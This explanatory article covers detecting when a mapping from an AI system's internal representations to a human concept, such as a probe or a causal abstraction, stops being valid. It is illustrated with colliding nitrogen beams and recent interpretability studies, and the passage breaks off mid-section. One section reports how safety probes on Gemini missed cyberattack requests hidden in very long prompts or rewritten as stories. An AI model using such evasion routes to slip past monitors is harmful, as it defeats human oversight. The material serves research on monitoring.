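# Detecting When a Human-AI Concept Mapping No Longer Holds

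## What is a concept mapping, and what does it mean to leave the region where it holds?

A concept mapping is a rule that translates an AI system's description of the world into the terms of a human concept. An AI that predicts its surroundings uses whatever variables predict well, which may be pixel statistics or millions of numbers that nobody has named. People describe the same surroundings with concepts such as temperature, ownership or injury. If a person wants to know whether anyone in a building is injured, the mapping has to turn the AI's variables into a yes or a no. Engineers usually fit the mapping to cases where people already know the answer. It may work well on similar cases and fail on others, and a failed translation can look just like a successful one. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, worry about this happening in very capable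 systems that represent the world in unfamiliar ways. Engineers who put neural networks into cars and aircraft have a similar but more immediate worry.

A *world model* is the set of variables and rules a person or an AI uses to represent and predict the world, and a *state* is one complete setting of those variables. A *concept mapping* takes a state of the AI's world model and returns the value of a human concept, called the *reading*.

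*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an early formal version of a concept mapping. De Blanc considers an agent whose goals are defined in terms of one world model and which then adopts a better model. He proposes a function φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old. If U gives the worth of each old state, then U applied to the output of φ gives the worth of each new one. In his worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four positions and discovers that it has five. He used a search program to look for the φ, and a function in the other direction, that let each model simulate the other as closely as possible. The resulting φ matched the ends of the corridor to the ends and split the new middle position almost evenly, 0.503 to 0.496, between the two old middle positions.

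Every column of φ is a probability distribution over old states, so φ translates every new state, even one that corresponds to nothing in the old model. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes how a physical system can carry out a computation, using a partial map from low-level to high-level states. Some low-level states may therefore have no high-level counterpart. The same allowance matters for human concepts, which might not apply in every state. The *validity region* of a mapping is the set of states in which the concept applies and the mapping's reading is right.

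Neural networks rarely come with a readable list of variables, but an engineer can inspect a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. One common form of concept mapping is a *probe*, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from those activations. A simple probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, whatever the activations are.

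### Two beams of nitrogen

A gas is a good running example because people understand both world models involved. Suppose an AI tracks the position and velocity of every molecule in a tank of nitrogen and has no variable for temperature. A person asks how warm the gas is.

Kinetic theory supplies the mapping. As Puglisi, Sarracino and Vulpiani (2017), in *Temperature in and out of equilibrium*, recount, Clausius showed that for an ideal gas m⟨v²⟩ = kT. Here m is the mass of a molecule, v is one component of its velocity, the angle brackets stand for an average over the molecules, and k is Boltzmann's constant. Adding up the three directions gives

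T = m⟨|v|²⟩ / 3k

where |v| is a molecule's full speed. Say that engineers compare this formula with a thermometer in a few hundred tanks of still nitrogen between 260 and 320 kelvin (K), and that it agrees every time. Those tanks are the *trusted set*, the examples on which people know the mapping to be right.

Now the tank holds two beams of nitrogen heading straight at each other, with half the molecules in each. They all move at 500 metres per second and have had little time to collide. A nitrogen molecule has a mass of about 4.65 × 10⁻²⁶ kilograms, so m|v|² is 1.16 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Dividing by 3k gives 281 K, or 8 °C, which is well inside the range that the engineers checked.

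The gas has no such temperature. The concept depends on thermal equilibrium, and Puglisi and colleagues trace it to the zeroth law of thermodynamics, under which two systems that are each in equilibrium with a third are in equilibrium with each other. This is why one number per system is enough to tell which bodies would exchange heat on contact. The beams are not in equilibrium even among themselves. In a gas at equilibrium, Clausius's formula would give the same figure along every axis. Here it gives 842 K along the beams and 0 K along each of the two axes across them, and the 281 K is the average of those three figures.

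It also doesn't predict the temperature the gas will eventually reach. If the molecules start without any rotation and the walls let no heat through, collisions will eventually bring the gas to about 168 K, because rotation will take up two fifths of the energy. Subtracting the gas's overall drift before averaging is the usual precaution, but it doesn't help here because the two beams cancel and the drift is zero.

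The reading "281 K" looks like a correct one. The formula only squares, averages, multiplies and divides, so it gives a number for any velocities. Someone with the list of velocities can spot the problem immediately, but the reading alone is not enough, because a tank of ordinary cool nitrogen would have produced the same one. A *detector*, meaning a procedure that flags states suspected of lying outside the validity region, therefore needs more information than the reading.

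### Wrong readings and unsettled concepts

Someone who asks for the tank's temperature presumably wants to know something such as whether it would feel cool to their hand or register as cool on a thermometer. They can tell this from a reading of 281 K in still nitrogen, but not in the beams. Anyone may define temperature as mean kinetic energy, suitably scaled, which makes 281 K correct by definition, but they still couldn't use that number to tell whether the tank would feel or register as cool in the beams.

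Suppose a bottle of nitrogen at 281 K is in the hold of an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second. If the AI records velocities relative to the ground, the aircraft's motion adds about 70 K and the mapping returns 351 K, or 78 °C. This is simply a mistake, because the nitrogen does have a temperature. A thermometer in the bottle would show it, and a better mapping would recover it by subtracting the aircraft's velocity.

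A better mapping would not recover the temperature of the beams, because people's use of the word has never settled what that temperature would be. According to *Brownian Thermometry Beyond Equilibrium* (2019), the existence of temperature as a concept is "a priori questionable" far from equilibrium. Physicists have proposed "effective temperatures" for some such systems, but Puglisi and colleagues report that a general framework is still lacking for granular materials, turbulence and active matter, whose particles propel themselves. Picking one of these proposals would extend the concept to a case it did not already cover.

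In some intermediate cases, the concept still applies but the person's question needs refining. For example, a room with a hot radiator has no single temperature, but each small region of air is close enough to equilibrium to have its own, so the person needs to specify where in the room they mean.

*The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn what people value, makes much the same distinction. It treats most of what people care about as latent variables, things in a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly. It then asks what, if anything, a given latent variable corresponds to in the world. "Tree" refers to a pattern that even an alien with a very different world model could recognise, since examining one tree tells you something about others. "Ghost" probably refers to nothing, but a probe trained to detect "the ghosts are happy" would still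 return a probability.

More labelled examples can correct a wrong reading, but they can't help where the concept has no settled application, because there are no correct labels to collect. People then have to decide what they want the word to cover. Such cases often arise by splintering, when features that jointly defined a concept stop occurring together, as thermometer readings and mean kinetic energy do in the beams.

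A definition from the engineering literature covers only part of this. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model f as the set of inputs x for which f(x) = Ω(x), where Ω(x) is the true answer. The bottle on the aircraft is clearly outside that scope. For the beams, there is no Ω(x) to compare with. Guérin and colleagues face a similar problem when a classifier receives a kind of object it has no label for, and they count every answer as an error. That convention is sensible for a safety monitor, but it doesn't distinguish a mapping that needs fixing from a question that needs rethinking.

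### Familiar states and valid mappings

Machine-learning researchers call an unfamiliar input *out-of-distribution* (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different distribution than the examples used for training or calibration. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) separates shifts that leave the right label unchanged, such as a dog in a raincoat, from shifts that introduce a new kind of thing, such as a fox shown to a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. A mapping might well hold for the dog in the raincoat, but it cannot hold for the fox. Familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore each fall inside or outside the region where a mapping holds.

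| State | Mapping | Gas | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Valid | Still nitrogen at 290 K | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" |
| Unfamiliar | Valid | Still nitrogen at 900 K, where the formula continues to hold | A cat photograph brightened until it is washed out, still labelled "cat" |
| Familiar | Invalid | The opposed beams, described only by density and mean energy | An ordinary photograph of a frog that gets the wrong label |
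| Unfamiliar | Invalid | The opposed beams, described by every molecule's velocity | An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier |

The beams appear twice because whether they look familiar depends on which description the detector receives. Their density and mean energy match those of a tank in the trusted set, but their velocities don't match anything in it.

The washed-out cat and the misread frog come from Guérin and colleagues, who brightened images from a standard collection of small photographs. At the strongest setting, their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 37.9%, but it still classified the cat correctly. It misclassified the frog even though that image was unaltered. Errors like this on familiar images limit how many mistakes a detector can catch by checking for familiarity. In 18 experiments with new kinds of object, the researchers simulated a perfect OOD detector, which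 rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. In the median experiment, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors.

Real detectors measure familiarity only indirectly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the popular ones check whether an input produces atypical features inside the network, or whether the network's choice of label is uncertain. A cat-dog classifier may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the airplane has the features the classifier uses to tell them apart. These detectors use atypical features or label uncertainty as a proxy for unfamiliarity, which is itself a proxy for the mapping no longer holding.

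Aviation engineers have started to treat these questions separately. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three checks for a camera system that finds the runway during landing: whether the flight is within the operating conditions the designers specified, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether this model is likely to be wrong on that image. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes checking inside the model and discarding its estimate if the internal features it relies on are absent. As in the nitrogen example, an image can look normal and yield a confident number even when those features are missing.

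### Misses, false alarms and base rates

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each state and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. They can miss an invalid state or raise a false alarm on a valid one. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of invalid states caught against the share of valid states wrongly flagged at each threshold (Flach, 2016, *ROC Analysis*).

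The area under this curve, the AUROC, summarizes it in one number. Albert Einstein College of Medicine's *area under roc curve* explains it as the share of all pairs of one sick and one healthy patient in which the sick patient has the higher predicted risk. For a detector, the AUROC is the probability that a random invalid state scores above a random valid one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a standard detector based on distance between features reached 0.537. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two animals overlapped.

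When the *base rate*, the share of all states that are invalid, is low, most of a detector's alarms can be false even if its AUROC is high. Suppose that 1 state in 1,000 is invalid, and that a detector catches 95% of invalid states and raises false alarms on 5% of valid ones. If it gives only a yes or a no, its AUROC is 0.95. Among 100,000 states, it flags 95 of the 100 invalid ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 valid ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are right.

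People find this hard to believe. Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math* reports that only 14 of 61 physicians, hospital staff and medical students gave the correct answer, 2 percent, to nearly the same question about a disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* (Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel, 2026) gives the example of a coronavirus test that catches 80% of infections and correctly clears 98% of healthy people. A positive result is right 2.0% of the time when 5 people in 10,000 are infected, and 81.6% of the time when 1 in 10 is infected.

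The same thing can happen when a detector moves from the laboratory to the world. If researchers test the nitrogen detector on equal numbers of valid and invalid states, 95% of its alarms will be right. Where only 1 state in 1,000 is invalid, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1% for even half of its alarms to be right. The detector may still be worth running. An alarm raises the chance that a state is invalid from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 54, and no alarm lowers it to about 1 in 19,000. Engineers with a slower and better check could therefore apply it to the 5,090 states that set off an alarm instead of all 100,000, though 5 invalid states would go unchecked.

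## How can the region where a mapping holds be defined and measured?

People use a gas's temperature to predict other things, such as its pressure on the walls of its tank. They can test the mapping by making such a prediction in two ways. They can translate the AI's list of velocities into a temperature and work out the pressure from their own model of gases. Or they can run the AI's model until the molecules hit the walls and translate the outcome into a pressure. The two pressures should match where the mapping holds.

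The human model here is the ideal gas law, which gives a pressure of nkT on every wall, where n is the number of molecules per unit volume. For still nitrogen, the routes give the same pressure. For the opposed beams, the mapping gives T = mv²/3k, where v is the speed of each molecule, so the law predicts a pressure of nmv²/3 on all six walls of a box-shaped tank. In the detailed model, half the molecules are heading for each end wall, so nv/2 of them strike each unit of its area per second, and each delivers a momentum of 2mv as it bounces back. The pressure is therefore nmv² on the two end walls, which is three times the prediction, and zero on the four side walls, because no molecules hit them.

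*Causal abstraction* is the general form of this requirement. Let s be a detailed state, τ the mapping, L the detailed model and H the human one. The mapping holds at s if

τ(L(s)) = H(τ(s))

so that running the detailed model and then translating gives the same result as translating and then running the human model. The validity region is then the set of states for which the equation is true.

Which states those are depends on what H predicts. If the person's model covered only the molecules' energy of motion, 3kT/2 for each, the beams would pass, because the mapping calculates temperature from that same energy. So people have to decide what they will use the concept for before they can define a validity region. They also need a sound way to translate the outcome, here from impacts into pressure, and that translation has its own validity region.

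### Allowed interventions

The abstraction is "causal" because it should also hold when someone changes the system. Suppose someone slowly slides one wall of an insulated tank inwards by 1% of the tank's length. According to the human model, nitrogen at 281 K warms by 0.4%, to about 282 K, whichever wall they move. In the beams, moving a side wall leaves the reading unchanged, while moving an end wall speeds the molecules up and raises the reading by 2%, to nearly 287 K.

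Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, build such changes into the definition. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. An intervention sets some variables by hand and lets the rest follow. Beckers and Halpern attach a set of *allowed interventions* to each model, and the two routes have to agree for these only:

τ(L(u, i)) = H(u′, i′)

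Here u stands for the background conditions, i for an allowed intervention on the detailed model, and u′ and i′ for their counterparts in the human model.

In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, there are 99 voters and a campaign that can run either or both of two advertisements. The high-level model replaces the voters with the vote totals of three groups of 33. This works if the only allowed interventions are running or pulling an advertisement. If someone sets voter 3's vote directly, no change to a group total clearly corresponds to that. In another example, the detailed model records an object's velocity, height and mass, and the high-level model records only its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass changes both energies, but setting it to 2 kilograms doesn't correspond to any particular pair of energies, because they also depend on velocity and height. Beckers and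 Halpern therefore disallow interventions on mass alone and allow those that set all three variables.

This was an early way to say that an abstraction needs to hold only in some circumstances, but with few allowed interventions and few background conditions, almost any abstraction passes. Beckers and Halpern show that under an earlier definition, two completely unrelated models can each count as a transformation of the other if each has only one possible background condition and no interventions are allowed. They respond by requiring agreement under all background conditions. That is too strict for the gas. The opposed beams are a possible starting condition, so the temperature mapping would fail outright, although it works for every tank that most people will ever encounter. A list of allowed interventions restricts which changes to consider, but someone still has to find the states in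 which the mapping works.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Researchers usually don't know which activations in a neural network carry which concept, so they guess and test the guess by swapping activations. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small, an early 12-layer language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, stores the result and then adds the third.

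Suppose the base input is 2 + 3 + 4 and the source input is 5 + 1 + 7. Under the hypothesis, the network stores the sum of the first two numbers, which is 5 for the base and 6 for the source. Replacing the stored 5 with 6 would change the base answer from 9 to 6 + 4 = 10. To test this, the researchers run the network on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold the stored sum from the source run into the base run, and check whether the network answers 10. This is an *interchange intervention*, and *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the causal model's.

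The stored sum is rarely confined to a few dedicated neurons, so a common method called distributed alignment search looks for weighted sums of activations to swap. It adjusts the weights until as many swaps as possible produce the expected output. Because the method uses weighted sums, the mapping is linear.

Pîslar and colleagues found that the network kept the three numbers separate in its early layers and had finished adding them by the eleventh. In the layers between, every nontrivial hypothesis got a middling interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). They ask whether a score of 70% would mean that the hypothesis is mostly right or that it is a misleading account of what the network does. Earlier researchers had looked for the largest set of inputs on which every swap succeeds, but a single failed swap disqualified a set.

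Their alternative assigns different inputs to different causal models. For each candidate model, a search program collects as many inputs as it can while keeping the IIA among them above a chosen threshold. The program assigns the largest collection to its model, then repeats the search on the remaining inputs. It assigns inputs that fit no candidate to a trivial model, in which the network computes the whole answer in one step. The trivial model passes every swap because the copied activations already contain the answer, but it explains nothing. The share of inputs assigned to the other models measures how much the researchers have explained.

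The method was also tested on a task with 64 short logical formulas. In one comparison, two models combined covered 88% of the formulas with no failed swaps, while the models on their own covered less than half. With the threshold lowered to 80%, every model, single or combined, covered all the formulas. The measured region therefore depends on the threshold, and a lenient threshold can make a poor mapping look valid everywhere.

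### Sorting inputs by where the mapping works

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure for finding the boundary of a single mapping. The procedure first discards every input the network answers wrongly, so that a failed swap points to a fault in the interpretation rather than the network. It then finds a candidate mapping, for instance by distributed alignment search.

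Next they draw a graph in which each input is a dot, and they join two dots if swapping succeeds in both directions. The mapping works perfectly on a set of inputs if every dot in the set is joined to every other. Finding the largest such set is computationally hard, and a few failed swaps would break up an otherwise good set. Li and colleagues therefore accept sets in which at least 98% of the pairs are joined. Their program starts from each of the ten best-connected dots in turn and keeps adding whichever dot leaves the set most densely joined.

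Finally, they train a classifier to predict which set a new input belongs to. The classifier can do this without any swaps, which could make the method useful as a detector.

Their simplest task shows what such a boundary can look like. They trained GPT-2 small to work out

o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3

where o1, o2 and o3 are simple facts about a row of six symbols, such as whether the second matches the fourth. They then looked for the final answer, o5, at a place in the seventh layer where the network had not finished computing it. The best mapping they found there had an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split into two groups. In one, "o1 and o2" was always false, and in the other it was always true.

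This is because the activations at this place carry o3. When "o1 and o2" is false, o5 equals o3, so a mapping that actually reads o3 always gives the right value for o5. But suppose "o1 and o2" is true for the base input, while both "o1 and o2" and o3 are false for the source. The source's o5 is then false, so the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the base's answer to false. The swap changes only o3, however, so the network still answers true because "o1 and o2" is still true.

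This is splintering on a small scale, since o3 and o5 agree throughout one region and differ outside it. The researchers used the failure to work out how to repair the hypothesis. They added "o1 and o2" as a variable, repeated the procedure, and recovered the order in which the network combines the three facts. They also ruled out the logically equivalent formula (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3).

The second task is closer to ordinary language. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model from Google, reads ten statements of the form "John fills a cup with beer" and then has to output the name of the person who filled a particular container. The hypothesis is that the model stores the position of the relevant statement and uses it to retrieve the name. If so, copying the activations from a question about the tenth statement into a question about the second should make the model output the name in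 the tenth.

Across all the prompts, only 24% of pairs were joined. The consistent set was mostly questions about the first three statements and the last one, and the mapping failed for questions about the middle statements. A rule based on position alone selected inputs with an IIA of 90% and 81% of pairs joined. A classifier that used the model's internal features did better, with an IIA of 98% and 97% of pairs joined. The activations evidently carry information beyond position about whether this mapping will work.

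This is the study's most encouraging result for detecting failed mappings, but the researchers tested the classifier only on new prompts from the same distribution, with the same sentence pattern and the same lists of 20 people, 20 containers and 20 liquids. They did not test it on a prompt with thirty statements, or on a story in which people fill containers and then exchange them. Because the classifier learned the boundary from examples, it can also fail on unfamiliar cases, and it will still put each of them in one group or the other.

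The third task, from the RAVEL benchmark, shows a different limit. Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, completes sentences about which language people speak in a given city. The researchers looked for activations that carry the language and nothing else about the city. The mapping had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out cases, and about 10% of pairs were joined. Sorting the inputs produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. IIA stayed very low for the remaining cities.

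That 98% is weaker evidence than it looks. If both cities are English-speaking, the swap shouldn't change the answer, so a mapping that copied nothing relevant would also pass. The same is true of the logic-task inputs for which "o1 and o2" is true, since the right answer is always "true". A consistent set can test a mapping only if the concept's value varies within it, as position does among the first three statements and the last. Li and colleagues conclude that the mapping separates a few large language clusters and doesn't represent language in general.

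All of these tests also require people to know the right answers already. To judge whether a swap succeeded, they must know what the human model predicts for both inputs. In the beams, which have no settled temperature, they could at most observe that the ideal gas law gives the wrong pressure.

### When the mapping is too flexible

A high IIA may say more about the mapping than about the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers may use any reversible mapping, however complicated, they can match any network to any algorithm for the same task with a perfect IIA. The theorem has five assumptions:

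- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as sentences can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to pair with the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The idea behind the proof is that if the activations still contain everything about the input, a complicated enough mapping can compute the answer the algorithm would give after the swap, then set the activations to values that make the network give that answer. The network then only outputs a result that the mapping has already computed.

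This happens in practice too. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models on completing sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" with the name of the other person in the story. With a flexible mapping, they got a perfect IIA even on models with random weights, which had not learned anything. To know the right explanation in advance, they also trained small networks to use a particular one of two logically equivalent formulas. From the second layer on, a linear mapping scored almost perfectly for the formula the network used and about 0.65 or 0.75 for the other. A flexible mapping scored almost perfectly for both.

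If a flexible mapping can succeed everywhere, high IIA in a region isn't evidence that the mapping holds there. Li and colleagues used less flexible methods, either linear mappings or copying whole sets of activations, but they added some flexibility by searching for the inputs on which the mapping succeeded. A large enough collection of inputs will usually contain some set that gives consistent results by chance. Their check on unseen inputs partly guards against this.

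Sutter and colleagues' own results provide the best replies to the objection. Their theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples, and they describe such a mapping as an extreme form of overfitting. For one rather implausible algorithm, their flexible mapping stayed near 50% after training on 1.28 million examples. It exceeded 99% on its training examples only when trained on 1,000, few enough to memorize.

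In the main experiments, the sentences for fitting and testing were different but shared some names. When the researchers used separate sets of names, the flexible mapping failed on the network with random weights. It remained perfect on the trained network, where a linear mapping also did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't, which the ordinary test had failed to do.

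Another reply is to allow only simple mappings. The IIA of linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's performance did, as one would hope of a measure of what the network has learned. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal argument, and other researchers have found concepts that networks do not represent linearly. For those concepts, a linear mapping could fail where a better one would hold. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case how complicated a mapping to allow. On present evidence, a researcher who reports a validity region should at least say how flexible the mapping was and test it on inputs with new content. Even then, the tests cover only the kinds of novelty the researcher thought to try.

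### Requiring consistency over a range of conditions

The methods described so far find a region after someone has fitted the mapping. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, choose the region first and fit the mapping to it. They call the probability distribution of a system's background conditions its environment. Most methods for learning abstractions assume a single environment, while Beckers and Halpern's strict version requires consistency in all environments. Felekis and colleagues require consistency in every environment within a fixed distance of the data's environment. They use the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one would have to move the values in one distribution to turn it into the other.

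Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It looks for the change of environment within the allowed distance that makes the mapping's error largest, and then it adjusts the mapping to reduce that error. The result comes with a guarantee. If the mapping is a matrix A, its worst squared error is at most the average over interventions of

(r_H + e + r_L‖A‖)²

where e is the mismatch in the original data, r_L and r_H are the largest shifts allowed in the detailed and the high-level data, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any change in its input. A mapping that magnifies small changes therefore gets a weak guarantee.

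In one test, the researchers learned to translate images of coloured digits into a shorter description, then corrupted all the test images with noise. Their method had an average error of 22,201 with an allowed distance of zero, 215 with the distance their theory recommended, and 48 with the distance that worked best in that setting. The best competing method had an average error of 471. On data from battery manufacturing, their method's error was 320 with a distance of zero and 297 with the recommended distance, a small difference compared with the standard deviations of about 150.

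The right distance is hard to choose in advance. When the researchers deliberately mismatched some interventions in a simulation of lung-cancer diagnosis, the recommended distance gave an error of 459, worse than the 306 they got with no protection. More data would allow a smaller distance, but the amount needed grows quickly with the number of variables. With six variables, halving the distance takes about 64 times as many samples. The method also assumes a linear mapping, and researchers must already know which variables influence which and how interventions at the two levels correspond. People do not have this knowledge for an AI whose world model they do not understand.

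The gas example shows a more basic difficulty, that a validity region need not be a ball. If the environment is the distribution of molecular velocities and the original gas is still nitrogen at 281 K, the opposed beams are about 520 metres per second away by the Wasserstein distance. Still nitrogen at 1,200 K is slightly further away, at about 530, yet the temperature formula works for it. Any ball centred on the original gas that includes the hot gas therefore also includes the beams. An algorithm that must do well throughout the ball would look for one mapping that suits both, when the right response is to keep the formula and exclude the beams.

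### Concepts that two models can share

Another approach is to identify what makes a concept translatable. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives two conditions for a latent, or inferred, variable. The world is first divided into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as well-separated chunks of a gas.

- *Mediation*: once the latent variable is known, the parts are independent, so learning more about one part tells you nothing further about the others.
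- *Redundancy*: all the information about the latent variable is present in every one of the parts.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The standard example is temperature in a gas at thermal equilibrium. Any chunk of the gas is enough to find the temperature, and someone who knows the temperature learns nothing more about one chunk by examining another. According to *Natural Latents*, such variables guarantee that a translation exists, and without further constraints, no other variables do.

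To see why the conditions help, suppose that a person and an AI make the same predictions about the chunks but use different latent variables. The person's variable is redundant, so it can be calculated from either chunk alone. The AI's variable mediates, so the two chunks are independent once its value is fixed. The two calculations of the person's variable must then also be independent, yet they always agree, which is possible only if fixing the AI's variable also fixes the result. The AI's variable therefore determines the person's, and some rule translates the first into the second.

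The two conditions also separate two of the earlier awkward cases. A room with a hot radiator fails redundancy because different regions of air give different temperatures. The opposed beams pass redundancy because every chunk gives 281 K, but they fail mediation because the temperature leaves out something the chunks have in common. Among tanks at 281 K, some may be still and others may contain beams pointing in various directions. Someone who knows only a tank's temperature can learn from one chunk that the tank contains beams and which way they point, which tells them a great deal about every other chunk.

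This suggests a check that needs no human labels for temperature. Someone would have to choose the parts and obtain many examples of them from the world or from the AI's own model. Redundancy is easier to test, because they would only need to apply the mapping to each part separately and see whether the readings agree. To test mediation, they could train a program to predict one part from the reading, then see whether adding a second part improves the prediction. If it does, the reading has left out something the parts share. If it doesn't, the program may simply have missed the connection, since thousands of variables can be connected in a great many ways.

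The examples also have to include cases where the concept might fail. If they include only still nitrogen, temperature passes both tests, and the result gives no sign that beams would be different. Even then, passing shows only that a good translation exists, and the one engineers fitted to their few hundred tanks could be a different one.

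## How do concept readings in current language models fail on unfamiliar inputs?

To read a concept such as truth from a language model, engineers usually train a linear probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give a standard recipe. The model splits a prompt into n tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at a chosen layer it computes a list of activations x for each token. The weighted sum of these activations, w·x, is the token's score, and the probe averages the scores over the prompt:

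f = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

It then adds a constant b and converts the result into a probability, 1 / (1 + e^−(f + b)). People label prompts 1 or 0, and a training program adjusts w and b in small steps to bring the probabilities closer to the labels. This training doesn't change the language model.

Like the temperature formula, this arithmetic gives an answer for any numbers. Take a prompt of one token with two activations, weights of 2 and −1, and b = 0. Activations of (1, 1) give a score of 1 and a probability of 73%. Activations of (10, 19) may be far from anything in the training examples, but they give the same score and probability because the two changes cancel out. Activations of (10, 1) give a score of 19 and a probability above 99.999%. An unfamiliar input can therefore get an ordinary reading, or a more confident one than any training example got.

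### Requests hidden in long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2025, to recognise prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. None of the training prompts was very long. For one test, the researchers hid cyberattack requests among whole source code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens.

The linear probe missed 13.7% of the attacks in short prompts and 99.1% of those in long ones. On long prompts, it flagged 0.9% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts, so its alarms barely helped distinguish the two. Monitoring only false alarms would not have revealed this failure, because their rate was so low.

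The averaging step is a likely cause. Suppose the request takes up 100 tokens that score +5 each, and 900,000 tokens of ordinary code score −1 each. The request raises the average from −1 to −0.9993.

An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, did only a little better and missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts cut this to 1.3% but cost 22 times as much. The researchers got most of that benefit while training only on short prompts, by averaging over a few neighbouring tokens at a time and taking the highest result. Their preferred probe of this kind missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the harmless long prompts. Gemini's activations had therefore contained the information, but the linear probe had combined it in a way that suited only short prompts. The improved probe still missed 42% of attacks that another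 model had rewritten as stories.

### Truth and surface wording

Sometimes the activations themselves seem to be the problem. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether truth probes still work after changes that preserve a statement's meaning. They trained over 2,000 probes on ten open models from the OLMo, OLMo-2, Llama and Gemma families. The statements ranged from simple facts about cities and animals to exam questions paired with possible answers. They added up to five typos, inserted stray punctuation as often as every five characters, reordered the words to sound like Yoda, and machine-translated the statements into French and Spanish.

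They measured how unfamiliar the changed text was by its *perplexity*. A perplexity of 10 means the model's prediction of each next token was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

On the original simple statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. On all four sets of statements, AUROC fell as perplexity rose, but the rate varied widely between models. For the simple statements, AUROC barely declined for Gemma 3 4B, with a slope of −0.07, while the slope was −1.53 for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model tested. On the exam questions, neither Gemma 3 model showed a clear decline. A larger model evidently doesn't guarantee steadier readings, though the smallest Llama model was no better, since its AUROC started at only 0.59.

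Most researchers train a probe on one kind of text, freeze its weights and test it on another kind. If the probe fails, either its weights no longer suit the activations, or the activations no longer separate true statements from false ones. Haller and colleagues ruled out the first explanation by training and testing a new probe on each kind of changed text.

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that negation makes truth probes fail in medical question answering, while a change of register leaves the truth direction largely intact. But when Haller and colleagues retrained their probes on negated statements, the probes did as well as on the originals, so the information was still there and only the weights needed changing. On statements with typos, stray punctuation or Yoda's word order, probes did worse than on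 the originals even after retraining.

This is good evidence, but not proof, that some information was lost. The researchers chose the best layer using the original text and read only the last token of each statement, so the information could have moved to another layer or an earlier token. Some of the changes to the text may also have damaged its meaning, since a few typos in an obscure city's name could leave a person unsure which city it is.

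Translation reduced AUROC sharply without measurably raising perplexity, so a detector that relied on perplexity would have missed the drop. AUROC also fell about as steeply on exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly as on the full set, so a model's correct answers to the ordinary versions of questions are little assurance that a probe will work on the altered versions.

### Lost or encoded differently?

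Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, also trained over 2,000 probes and came to a different conclusion. Their main experiments probed Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B for one concept, whether the model's own answer is correct. They kept the text clean and changed the task. In the mildest test, the training examples came from the same dataset as the test questions. In the most severe, they came from a single dataset for a different task, such as summarising instead of answering questions.

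The researchers scored a probe by discarding the answers it rated least reliable and measuring how much the quality of the rest improved, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama, a probe on the middle layer scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 when trained on a mixture that left out the test dataset, and 0.32 when trained on one dataset from another task. The last score is well below the 0.57 that the model's own confidence achieved without training. For long answers, the probe's score fell from 0.32 to 0.04.

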